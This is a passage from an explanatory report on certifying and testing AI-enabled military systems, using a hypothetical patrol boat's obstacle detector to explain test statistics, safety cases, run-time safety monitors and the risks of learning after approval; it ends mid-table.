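Meanwhile, DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, but it doesn't replace the safety standard. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reported that the regulations and guidance for testing aircraft with AI lacked standard terms for what testers needed to describe, and in many cases had no terms at all.

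The *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) from SERC, a systems engineering research centre, called for AI to be held to the same safety and certification rigor as traditional mission-critical systems. That is a sensible aim, but applying the tasks used for those systems to a neural network wouldn't necessarily achieve it.

### The Army looks beyond the software

The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has taken a broader approach. Mutuel (2024) explained in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* that the command's safety office certifies equipment as safe for soldiers to use as intended. She thought current safety requirements probably weren't suited to AI. The office expected requests to release systems ranging from decision aids to AI that acts by itself but lets a person override it.

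By May 2024, the command had begun updating Regulation 385-17, its software safety policy. The planned update would cover every affected part of the process, which runs from rating severity and software control to judging defects and later changes, so the Army might change ratings that the Navy researchers were content to keep.

Meanwhile, the command was supplementing its usual hazard analysis with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control, not only of parts. Analysts first identify the losses to avoid. They then map who or what controls each process, look for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation, and work out how those actions could happen.

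For the patrol boat, they might examine the command "turn to starboard". It could be unsafe if the boat:

- doesn't turn when a fishing boat is ahead
- turns when another boat is to starboard
- turns too early, too late or in the wrong order with another command
- stops turning too soon or keeps turning too long

These questions overlap with the Navy's functional hazard analysis. The main difference is that STPA also covers causes in training, doctrine and the relationships between people and machines. Suppose the detector correctly finds a fishing boat and the controller correctly turns away, but an operator who expected the boat to stop orders a second turn. The combination causes a collision even though nothing has broken.

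Army analysts tried the method on aircraft that launch smaller uncrewed systems. Mutuel reported that it revealed missing interfaces and generated test cases spanning several disciplines. This is better evidence that the method is useful than an invented delivery service can provide, though she did not report how many hazards it found or how it compared with the usual method. The analysts also listed noncombatants among the people whose losses mattered, so a similar study of the patrol boat would consider the fishermen from the start, even if none of them took part.

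Mutuel considered such analysis promising but not a complete solution. It could lead the patrol boat's engineers to require the detector to recognise a wooden boat at 60 metres in the dark, and to write a test for that requirement. They would still have to decide how many successful tests were enough.

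## What evidence can show that a learned function is safe enough?

A programme that relied only on live tests would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss to show that the patrol boat's obstacle detector misses fewer than one fishing boat in 1,000. It would need about three million to show a miss rate below one in a million, and no navy could stage that many. Recent American and British guidance therefore combines live tests with simulation, records of the training data, and a written argument that connects them. The guidance is advisory and largely leaves each programme to decide how much evidence is enough.

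### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the detector misses a fishing boat with probability p in each encounter. The chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the true probability is below p, testers need enough clean encounters that a detector as bad as p would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

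Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small values of p the bottom is about −p, so n is roughly 3/p.

| Claim: the detector misses fewer than | Failure-free encounters needed | Time at 20 encounters a night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 nights |
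| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 nights |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 410 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 410,000 years |

The 95% means that a detector that isn't good enough would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

A good detector can also fail the test. One that misses one boat in 10,000 has a tenth of the miss rate claimed in the second row, but it still has about a 26% chance of at least one miss in 2,995 encounters. Testers can allow one miss if they decide to in advance, but the test then needs about 4,700 encounters.

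To rate the collision "improbable", the programme has to argue that its chance is below about one in a million, but it can use a second sensor to help meet that figure. If tests showed that the detector and a separate radar each miss fewer than one boat in 1,000, and if their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same boat less than once in a million encounters. The programme would then need about 3,000 trials of each sensor instead of three million trials of the detector alone, with slightly lower confidence in the combined result. But a low wooden hull among waves may be hard for both sensors to detect, and 3,000 trials would contain too few misses to show whether the sensors tend to miss the same boats.

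### What the calculation assumes

The test encounters must have the same mix of conditions as service. Suppose only 30 of the 2,995 involved a wooden boat on a rainy night. Thirty clean results support only the claim that the system misses no more than about one in ten such encounters. If the Navy then sent the patrol boat to a coast where half of all encounters were of this kind, the tests couldn't rule out an overall miss rate of nearly one in 20.

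According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), this kind of mismatch has three main causes. The training data may omit some operating conditions, engineers may have trained the system on simulations that differ from reality, or situations that were rare in training may become common in service. Ordinary training makes the last problem worse because it often achieves a low average error by allowing more mistakes on rare cases.

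In combat, an enemy helps choose the conditions. An enemy who discovered that the detector misses wooden boats would presumably send them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that no data exists on how adversaries would behave in a future conflict, and that adversaries actively mislead American observers.

The encounters must also be independent. A camera taking ten pictures a second produces 2,995 in about five minutes, possibly all of the same fishing boat, so counting each picture as a trial would prove very little. Separate encounters on one night are better, but they share the same moonlight, sea state and salt on the lens. Ten patrol boats tested at once in the same harbour also share the same light and sea state.

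Finally, the software must stay the same throughout. If the detector misses a boat on encounter 2,000 and engineers retrain it, they have a new model, and strictly speaking the count restarts at zero. Few programmes could follow that rule, so they need another reason to believe that earlier results still apply.

### What the 2025 guidebooks recommend

The Department of Defense published two guidebooks for government test teams in 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and one on autonomous systems followed in September. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish such guidebooks from the instructions and manuals that set requirements. The relevant manual for operational testing is *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December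 2024.

In the February guidebook, the Department of Defense concedes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. These components are hard to predict, and they change so often during development that old results are difficult to apply to new versions. The Department wants testers to join a programme while developers are still writing the requirements, so that the testers can identify any requirements that could not realistically be tested. No test programme could confirm, for example, that a system detects every small craft.

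Test teams also need to define the operating conditions. In the September guidebook, the Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces, each with many factors. For the patrol boat, the list might include rain, fog, wave height, moonlight, distance, hull material and the number of other vessels nearby. The Department estimates that the combinations could easily reach billions or trillions.

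Simulation is the only practical way to try so many combinations. Computers can run an autonomous system through trillions of simulated scenarios, enough to satisfy the formula for a claim of one in a billion, but the claim would apply only to simulated fishing boats. The Department acknowledges that simulations often fail to capture the complexity of real warfare, so test teams have to validate them. Engineers could recreate several hundred live encounters in the simulator and compare the results. If the simulated detector found wooden boats at 200 metres and the real one found them only at 80, the simulator would not be reliable for that kind of encounter.

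Testers should also search for failures instead of waiting for them. The recommended methods include adversarial testing, automated searches for outliers and boundaries, and tests of failure paths. A search on the patrol boat's detector might vary the rain, distance and hull height until detection fails. This usually finds faults much faster than random encounters do, but it can't measure how often the detector would fail in service, because the testers have chosen hard cases. A programme needs both kinds of test and should keep their results separate.

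The Department recommends testing throughout a system's life, starting with small experiments on individual components, moving on to larger assemblies and then the complete platform, and continuing after the military has accepted the system. It criticises the "fly-fix-fly" habit of correcting safety problems only after they cause a failure. It also expects some companies to claim that important data is proprietary and refuse to share it with government evaluators. That would make it hard for a reviewer to find out, for example, whether the training pictures included wooden boats.

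The September guidebook covers this question thoroughly, but the Department doesn't claim that the guidebook's methods guarantee success. It says that no single method can produce enough evidence, and that test teams should combine the results of different methods into one argument for the system's safety and effectiveness.

### AMLAS and the safety case

Engineers in nuclear power, railways and aviation have long written safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It starts with a claim such as "the detector meets its safety requirements in coastal waters". Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until each rests on a particular piece of evidence, and they record their assumptions.

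The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages, which engineers work through alongside development and repeat when they find problems.

| Stage | What the engineers must show | Main evidence |
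|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the component must do for the whole system to be safe | Descriptions of the component, system and environment; safety requirements |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable targets for the model capture those safety requirements | Performance and robustness targets; expert reviews or simulations |
| 3. Data | That the data is good enough to train and check the model | Data requirements and the reasons for them; three datasets; a log of how engineers produced them; validation results |
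| 4. Learning | That the developers chose and trained the model sensibly | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its targets on data the developers haven't used | Independent test results; mathematical proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | That the model still works inside the real system | Log of assumptions; integration test results; monitoring arrangements |

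The York researchers illustrate the method with a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. In stage 1, they require the detector to find the sign in 95% of pictures taken within 80 metres of it, with fewer than 1% false detections per picture. In stage 2, they translate these requirements into an average score of at least 0.90 on a standard measure of detection, and require the model to keep that score in rain, fog, glare and poor light.

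A reviewer should examine that translation closely, because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. A ship detector that recognises steel ships almost perfectly but wooden boats poorly could still score above 0.90. The National Academies describe an alternative in which engineers list the situations a system will meet and set a separate error target for each, with stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm.

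In stage 5, people independent of the developers test the model on difficult but realistic cases. They may also use formal verification, which is mathematical proof that the model has some property. For example, Paterson and colleagues describe a method that can prove that fog below a certain density won't make the model misclassify any picture in the verification set. The proof doesn't cover other pictures, and such methods can't yet handle the large networks in many industrial systems. The Department of Defense recommends formal methods to complement physical testing, but the National Academies concluded that verifying large networks still must rely on tests.

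Stage 6 matters because the model at sea may differ from the one in the laboratory. A small onboard computer may need to store the trained weights less precisely, which can make the model less accurate. In the York method, engineers repeat the verification tests on the actual hardware. The method also includes monitoring in service, with a way to switch to another component or mode if performance drops.

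Researchers have applied AMLAS to a sepsis treatment adviser, an emergency braking system and a wildfire alert, among others. These studies show that people outside the original team can follow the method, but they don't show that it prevents accidents. AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before deployment, so it would suit the patrol boat's detector better than a navigation program that learned by trial and error. The researchers list several unsolved problems, including how to define precise safety measures and justify the data requirements.

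### A ship detector's training data

Stage 3 of AMLAS covers whether the data is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For example, the patrol boat's developers might choose those four properties as headings for their review of 50,000 labelled pictures of vessels.

- **Relevance:** Most of the pictures came from cameras on a harbour wall, several metres higher than the patrol boat's camera. From above, a low hull stands out against the water, but from the boat it may disappear behind a wave.
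- **Accuracy:** Some of the people labelling the pictures drew a box around the whole hull, and others only around the part above the waves. The model could learn the wrong position or size.
- **Balance:** There are 30,000 pictures of steel ships but only 400 of wooden fishing boats.
- **Completeness:** Some pictures show wooden boats, and others show rainy nights, but none shows a wooden boat on a rainy night.

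The developers could collect more pictures from the patrol boat, correct faulty labels, and create synthetic scenes for the missing combinations. They would keep some pictures for internal tests. A separate team would collect the verification pictures and withhold them from the developers.

Covering every combination of conditions quickly becomes a lot of work. The York researchers' road example has six features, such as rain, fog and ambient light, each with three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. Some of these could never occur, but the developers would have to justify leaving them out.

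### Claims instead of a checklist

Employees of the Defense Department, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory proposed a broader approach in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The framework begins with the claim that the system will do its job within a defined scope, throughout its life, without unacceptable risk. Developers then define smaller claims and decide what evidence would support each one.

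The process has three phases. To prepare, developers describe the system and its mission, write the claims, and agree on how people will review the evidence. They establish assurance by testing, fixing problems and retesting until the stakeholders accept the case. They maintain assurance by monitoring the system in service and reassessing it when something important changes.

Level-of-rigor tasks, including those researchers have proposed for AI, start with the work to be done, while the claims-based framework starts with what has to be true. If the claim is that the detector finds wooden boats at 60 metres in the dark, a developer who had finished every task on a list but had no night pictures would have no evidence for it.

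The framework also covers several reviews at once. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose cybersecurity testers look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical reliability. Both groups could be satisfied without asking whether a deceptive pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously. To support a claim that the robot moves safely, somebody would have to consider that attack.

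The framework still has steps and required documents, so it resembles a checklist in places. It also doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, a method for assessing risk, or who should do what. Developers have to set the criteria that stakeholders use to express their confidence. Kapusta and colleagues left these choices open so that programmes could use existing standards and reuse their evidence. As a result, two patrol boat programmes could follow the framework equally well and accept very different detectors. Kapusta and colleagues also acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply the framework.

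### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

All this guidance is meant to connect two professions that rarely work together, machine learning research and safety engineering. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, called this divide the most important finding of their 2025 study. An expert committee wrote the study with funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The committee found minimal interaction between the two professions and thought that machine learning researchers seemed ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks.

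Machine learning researchers usually try to improve average performance on a shared set of test examples, while safety engineers want a written specification, an explanation for each failure, and confidence that the component will work in rare conditions as well as common ones. For a learned component, the training examples have to serve as the specification.

The best image classifier the National Academies cite was wrong 3.0% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, while a common target for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion. The Academies concluded that existing machine learning methods can't close this gap alone.

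The comparison is rough, but the gap is so large that the flaws don't change the conclusion. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper, and the study describes knowledge only up to the end of 2024, so newer models may do better. Many wrong labels are also harmless. The patrol boat will steer around a trawler even if the detector calls it a ferry. But if a newer model made 100 times fewer mistakes, its error rate would still be 300,000 times higher than the target, and nobody could run the three billion trials needed to show that a model met the target.

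The committee therefore wanted engineers to design the whole system on the assumption that its learned parts will make mistakes. Engineers can add other sensors, have the model estimate its uncertainty, and make the system act more cautiously when that uncertainty is high. If the patrol boat's detector couldn't identify something 100 metres ahead, the boat could slow down and scan again. A simpler monitor could also intervene when the learned part reaches a set limit.

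The National Academies also recommended checking whether a model has learned the right thing. One system that appeared to distinguish bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. Testers can change the background and see whether the answer changes. For the patrol boat, they might show the model the same fishing boat on calm, grey and moonlit water.

Any safety case, however carefully written, is limited because some assumptions can't be checked before deployment. For example, a detector that warns of unfamiliar objects may work well on every unfamiliar object the testers have collected, but the testers can't know whether these resemble what the boat will meet next year.

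### Can a safety case justify a decision already made?

A developer who writes a safety case usually wants to conclude that the function is safe enough, and the Navy may already have announced a delivery date and trained the crews. The developer may then look for evidence that supports the claim and overlook evidence against it, so the safety case becomes a justification for a decision already made. Templates can add to the problem. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately could be dangerous.

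Their road example shows how easily this could happen. The data requirements include an equal number of samples for every road sign. There are too few pictures of some wildlife warning signs, so the researchers combine these signs into one class and treat the data as balanced. That may be reasonable for wildlife signs. But if the patrol boat's developers combined wooden fishing boats, canoes and inflatable dinghies into "small craft", they could report balanced data with hardly any pictures of the boats the patrol boat was most likely to hit.

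The main reply is that a safety case at least shows the reasoning. A reviewer can see that the developers merged the classes, ask why, and demand separate results for wooden boats. A list of completed tasks may hide that choice. Kapusta and colleagues make this openness a guiding principle, so that testers, operators and senior officials can all see which data supports each claim.

This is a good reply if reviewers have the time and information to use what they see. They should agree on the pass marks before anyone knows the test results, and keep the verification data away from the developers. They also need access to data that a company may call proprietary, and someone assigned to look for evidence against the claims. A two-hour presentation to the weapon safety board wouldn't leave much time for that, so the software panel would probably have to do most of the work.

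The Department of Defense gives an example of how strong the pressure to field a system before testing is complete could be. Commanders want an autonomous system for an upcoming combat operation. Testers haven't tried it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but using it immediately could save lives. The Department asks whether commanders could ethically use the system but doesn't answer. A safety case couldn't settle that question either, but the official who signs for the risk could use it to see which conditions nobody has tested.

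## Can a simpler monitor keep a learned component within safe limits?

A simple monitor can stop a learned component from steering a vessel into danger if the monitor has reliable information about the danger and can take a safe action in time. Reviewers can then focus on the monitor and the safe action, which are ordinary code, and assume the learned component might do anything. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. It works well for limits on position, speed and time, but does little to prevent errors such as mistaking a fishing boat for a hostile vessel.

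The safe action can be much cruder than the behaviour it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the Simplex principle, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple, verified one. The simple controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety. For example, the patrol boat's neural network might weave through a fishing fleet, while its backup controller can only slow down and stop.

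### Deterministic checkpoints

In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point at which a person or a program reviews what the autonomous software plans to do. The reviewer gives or refuses approval if the function needs it, and decides whether to step in if the function runs under supervision. A sailor approving a route and a program comparing the route with a chart both count as checkpoints, though "deterministic" describes the program better.

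The checkpoint gives the autonomous function a task, has the resulting plan checked against set bounds, and authorises the plan if it passes. When a human must approve, the operator receives the plan and the result of the check.

Besides an operator's authorisation or oversight, the Department lists three kinds of bound for functions that matter for safety:

- duration, such as letting the network steer the patrol boat for six hours
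- space, such as a charted area that the boat may not leave
- control of the vehicle, such as a maximum speed and rudder angle

The Department advises programmes to consider a software checkpoint when no person can approve or supervise a function, especially one that uses AI. Engineers can verify the checkpoint even if they can't verify the network. The checkpoint can also confirm that decisions arrive on time. If its planner freezes for ten seconds, a boat travelling at 20 knots continues for about 103 metres.

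### The parts of a run-time assurance system

The Department's guide cites a standard from ASTM, a standards organisation, as its example of a software checkpoint. The 2017 edition it cites, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, has been replaced by F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote the current edition for uncrewed aircraft and suggests it may also suit crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems. A boat's builders could borrow the design, but they wouldn't have to follow the standard unless their contract required it.

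| Part | What it does | On the patrol boat | Must developers assure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work | Neural network that chooses course and speed | No |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other parts use it | Rejects a compass reading of 400 degrees | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects what controls the system | Compares the distance to the nearest vessel with a limit | Yes |
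| Switch | Connects exactly one source to the controls | Passes on commands from the network or the backup | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system within its limits | Stops the boat | Yes |

"Assured" means that enough evidence shows the developers met an acceptable level of rigor. Under ASTM's approach, designers assess the hazards that a failure of the complex function could cause, and those hazards determine how rigorously they must develop the other four parts. On the patrol boat, a collision could kill someone and the monitor might be the last safeguard, so MIL-STD-882E would probably give the monitor's software an index of 1. That index requires analysing the code in detail, which is far more useful for a short program of readable rules than for a neural network.

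A network with a monitor still needs code analysis under the military standard, because the network's own index stays at 1 if someone could die. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

The US Air Force already uses this arrangement on F-16 fighters, with the pilot as the unassured part. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an automatic system takes control, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

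### Bounds, thresholds and coverage

Designers set a predefined bound that the system must never cross and an earlier trigger threshold that leaves time for recovery. After the system crosses the threshold, it may recover and return control to the complex function, or it may stay safe with the recovery function in control. If it also crosses the bound, run-time assurance has failed.

Designers must also work out the system's coverage, meaning all the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can also deal with it. ASTM requires designers to ensure that the system operates only in those conditions. If the radar can detect a fishing boat in heavy rain but the patrol boat can't stop in the storm's waves, those conditions are outside the coverage.

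### How early must the monitor act?

Suppose the patrol boat is travelling at 20 knots, or 10.3 metres a second. The monitor and engines take two seconds to react, the boat then needs 150 metres to stop, and the builders want it to stay at least 50 metres from any other vessel. The monitor must act at this distance:

(speed × reaction time) + stopping distance + margin = (10.3 × 2) + 150 + 50 ≈ 221 metres

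The bound is 50 metres and the trigger threshold is 221. If the braking force stays the same, the stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so slowing down helps a great deal:

| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Stopping distance | Margin | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 knots | 21 m | 150 m | 50 m | 221 m |
| 12 knots | 12 m | 54 m | 50 m | 116 m |
| 10 knots | 10 m | 38 m | 50 m | 98 m |

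If the radar reliably detects low wooden hulls only within 120 metres, the boat can't safely exceed about 12 knots, however good its network is.

All these figures assume that the other vessel is stationary. At 20 knots, the patrol boat takes about 31 seconds to react and stop. A fishing boat approaching at five knots covers another 80 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to act at about 301 metres.

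### What if the monitor uses the same sensor?

The calculation is useless if the monitor gets its distances from the learned detector. When the detector misses a wooden boat, the monitor has no distance to compare with 221 metres, so it does nothing.

The input manager probably wouldn't catch this. It can reject corrupted messages and impossible values, and compare readings with one another and with known patterns of movement. But if its only source is a camera picture in which the detector has found nothing, the data looks normal.

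Suppose the detector misses one boat in 1,000. The value of the monitor depends on how often its own source of information fails at the same time:

| Source of the monitor's distances | Boats that both systems miss |
|---|---|
| The learned detector | 1 in 1,000 |
| A radar that misses one in ten of the boats the detector missed | 1 in 10,000 |
| A radar that misses one boat in 1,000, regardless of what the detector missed | 1 in a million |

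A Department of Defense design precept asks programmes to minimise common-cause failures when the resulting risk is high or serious. A reviewer should therefore trace the monitor's data back to the physical sensor, because the detector and monitor may depend on the same data even if a diagram shows them as separate boxes.

### Trials on boats and a fighter jet

*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests a safety filter for uncrewed vessels. The filter changes each command just enough to keep the vessel safe, rather than handing control to a separate recovery function.

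The filter calculates h = d² − r², where d is the distance to another vessel and r is the safety radius, 15 metres in the simulations. While h is positive, the vessels are farther apart than the safety radius. The filter limits the rate at which h falls to the current value of h per second, so the two vessels may approach each other at up to (d² − r²) / (2d). This limit is 4.4 metres a second at 20 metres, about one at 16 metres, and zero at 15. The filter also assumes that the other vessel will make the most dangerous move it can.

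In the simulations, vessels repeatedly crossed a circle 64 metres wide at one to two metres a second. The researchers compared the filter with software that follows the international collision regulations, using 100,000 encounters for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Near misses (under 10 m) | Collisions (under 3 m) | Extra distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rules only | 929 | 34 | 3.6% |
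| Safety filter only | 174 | 0 | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 5.4% |

The lack of collisions in 100,000 simulated encounters is good evidence that the filter can catch dangerous commands from other software. If the encounters were independent, the result would support a claim, with 95% confidence, of fewer than about three collisions per 100,000 encounters. But the claim would cover only slow simulated vessels that know one another's positions. The researchers also ran three uncrewed vessels alongside a crewed boat for about an hour. The boat's driver deliberately ignored the collision rules at times, and the vessels still avoided the boat.

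The filter in those simulations corrected software that wasn't learned. Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, put a similar filter over small neural networks that steered up to eight real vessels towards imaginary swimmers. The filter overrode commands that would have brought vessels within 13 metres of each other, and the researchers reported that the vessels avoided collisions. The networks received the swimmers' positions as data, so the trial tested control over steering but not whether the networks could recognise objects at sea.

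*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a filter at much higher speeds, conducted with help from the US Air Force Test Pilot School. A modified F-16 made five flights in September 2024, with 14 test points. A human pilot, not an AI, tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. As the aircraft neared a limit, the filter gradually replaced the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The backup's share of control was e<sup>−βh</sup>, where h measured the remaining safety margin and engineers chose β, so the share reached 100% when no margin was left.

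The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and out of the forbidden airspace. However, it exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the filter's model assumes. Singletary and colleagues suggest that a larger margin could prevent these overshoots. They reported a 100% success rate, but ASTM counts any violation of a predefined bound as a failure. Their mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft with no wind, so a reviewer would need evidence that the real aircraft behaves closely enough like the model.

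### Mistakes without a boundary

A monitor can check whether the patrol boat's gun is pointing inside a permitted arc, whether the boat is inside the permitted area, and whether the operator's authorisation has expired. It can't check whether the target is hostile unless it can recognise hostile boats. The Navy needs the learned recogniser because a short list of verified rules can't do that reliably.

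Limits on when, where and in which direction the gun may fire still reduce the damage. If it may fire only in an area that fishing boats never enter, misidentifying one is less likely to kill anybody. In waters that fishermen share with attackers, the gun could stay within every limit and still fire at the wrong boat. A human checkpoint could help if the operator had information that didn't come from the recogniser. An operator who sees only the recogniser's label would have much the same difficulty catching its errors as a monitor that relies on the learned detector.

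### Recovery can cause the accident

In *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems*, Demmick (2016) of NOSSA listed "fail safe autonomy" among the critical gaps in the Navy-led update of the uncrewed systems guidance. One of his concerns was what an autonomous system should do when its first response to a problem doesn't work. His example was the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which both aircraft descended to avoid each other.

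The patrol boat could stop for a fishing boat and end up in the path of a ferry close behind. It could also turn away from another uncrewed vessel just as that vessel turned the same way. Reviewers therefore need to examine the recovery action in traffic, including encounters with vessels that have their own monitors.

### Nuisance activations

A monitor that often stops the patrol boat for no reason is a hazard too, and the crew may be tempted to switch it off. Suppose the radar scans every two seconds and mistakes a wave for another boat once in 1,000 scans. That is 1,800 scans an hour, so the patrol boat would make almost two unnecessary stops in that time.

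The builders could require two detections in a row before a stop. If the errors were independent, unnecessary stops would fall to about one every 556 hours, but a large wave could easily cause false detections in two successive scans. Waiting for the second scan also adds two seconds to the reaction time, so the monitor's threshold would have to increase from 221 metres to about 241.

ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the complex function and the recovery function. These aims can conflict, as they did on the F-16. Its filter began to act fairly far above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. Giving the backup more control near the floor could have reduced the bobbing, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some authority.

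### When no action is safe

Paine and colleagues also found that sometimes no command available to the boat filter met all the safety conditions, for example when vessels started too close together or when wind and current pushed them towards each other. The filter then relaxes the conditions as little as it can and tries to move the vessels apart, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee safety.

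Stopping may be safe for the patrol boat in an empty bay. But if the boat is under fire, or in a narrow channel with a tanker behind it, it may have no safe action left. The monitor would have had to intervene earlier to keep the boat out of that situation.

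## What happens if the system learns or is updated after approval?

If a system's decision logic changes after testing, the old tests no longer validate it. The new behaviour has to be validated before anyone relies on it for safety, whether the system changed itself at sea or its developer installed a new version in port. US guidance mostly follows this principle, but it does not rule out unvalidated learning during a mission.

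### Why learning cancels the earlier tests

Suppose the patrol boat's obstacle detector misses nothing in 2,995 test encounters, then learns on its first night in service to ignore glints from wave crests. The tests covered the detector before this change, so the results can't show whether it now also ignores wet wooden hulls.

Learning can also undermine the hazard analysis. Engineers analyse the states and modes they know about, but the Department of Defense warns that a machine may create new ones as it learns. The patrol boat might learn to save fuel by drifting with its engine off, and nobody would have planned how it should respond to an approaching ferry in that state.

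Identical machines soon differ if they learn separately, as when one patrol boat works in a busy harbour and another off an empty coast. If ten boats each adopted one change a week, the Navy would have 520 versions to validate in a year. An operator who knew one boat well could also misjudge another. The Department of Defense suggests that programmes consider copying validated behaviour to every machine of the same type. Programmes that combine changes from several boats need to test the combination, because changes that are safe separately may interact badly.

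### Learning mode, off and on

Two of the advisory 2021 safety precepts cover learning after approval. Under OSP-11, the operator should be able to disable learning mode. Under DSP-13, newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it.

With learning mode off, the patrol boat would work like this:

1. It leaves port with decision logic that engineers have already validated.
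2. During the mission, it may collect data and even develop new decision logic.
3. It may store the new logic but can't act on it.
4. Engineers later analyse and test the new logic, to the level of rigor that the function's criticality index requires.
5. If it passes, they can install it.

When learning mode is on, the boat can use new logic immediately. The operator might turn it on for all or part of a mission, and the programme can limit learning to certain tasks. Learning mode must be on while engineers train the boat, but they might replace its weapons with harmless equivalents. Learning mode would generally be off while people learn to operate the boat.

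The switch for turning off learning works only if engineers have isolated the learning function, so that disabling it doesn't affect behaviour they have already validated. Reviewers should also ask what happens when an operator turns learning off halfway through a mission. Unless the boat carried a copy of its original logic and returned to it, it would stop learning but keep the unvalidated behaviour it had already learned.

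The line between data and logic is also unclear. According to the Department of Defense, a system with learning off may still update data it uses to choose its behaviour. Yet the Department's glossary defines learning mode to include changes to the system's "knowledge base". If the patrol boat records a moored fishing boat as a permanent buoy, it may behave differently the next time it passes, even though its code hasn't changed. In a neural network, even the trained weights are data in a file. A programme should therefore list exactly which files can change while learning is off.

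### Can learning during a mission be worth the risk?

The Department of Defense says that a system must not be able to act on newly learned behaviour until that behaviour has been validated. A few paragraphs later, it says that the decision to enable learning during a mission depends on how the value of the new behaviour compares with the risks, including safety risks, of "using non-validated decision logic". Taken literally, the later statement would allow a system to act on behaviour that has not been validated, which the earlier one forbids.

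One way to reconcile them is to validate new behaviour during the mission, which the Department mentions as a possibility. But an onboard computer would have to do in minutes what takes a test team months, and learning already uses computing power that the boat needs for other work.

The other option is to let the boat learn only tasks that don't affect safety, since DSP-13 covers only safety functions. The patrol boat might be free to learn a better search pattern but not a new way to avoid collisions. This is more practical, though it can be hard to separate tasks that affect safety from those that don't. A search pattern that finds more smugglers might also take the boat closer to shore, where it meets more fishermen.

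Engineers can make learning after approval safer by setting fixed limits that it can't change, such as a maximum speed and a permitted area. They can then validate the limits and spend less effort validating each change within them. Where learning could still affect safety, turning it on exposes people to a configuration that nobody has tested. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official with the right authority should accept that risk before learning is turned on. OSP-11 lets an operator turn learning off but gives no one authority to turn it on.

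### Why a small retraining can change behaviour anywhere

More commonly, the model stays frozen at sea, and its developer retrains it ashore and issues a new version. This prevents unsupervised changes, but the new version still needs to be tested.

The toy detector from earlier stops the boat if the weighted sum of an object's heat and outline is above 1. Suppose the version in service, with weights of 0.8 and 0.9, keeps stopping for flocks of gulls. The developer retrains it, and the second weight falls to 0.8:

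| Object | Heat | Outline | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel ship | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.70, stop | 1.60, stop |
| Flock of gulls | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.01, stop | 0.96, carry on |
| Wooden boat | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.05, stop | 0.96, carry on |

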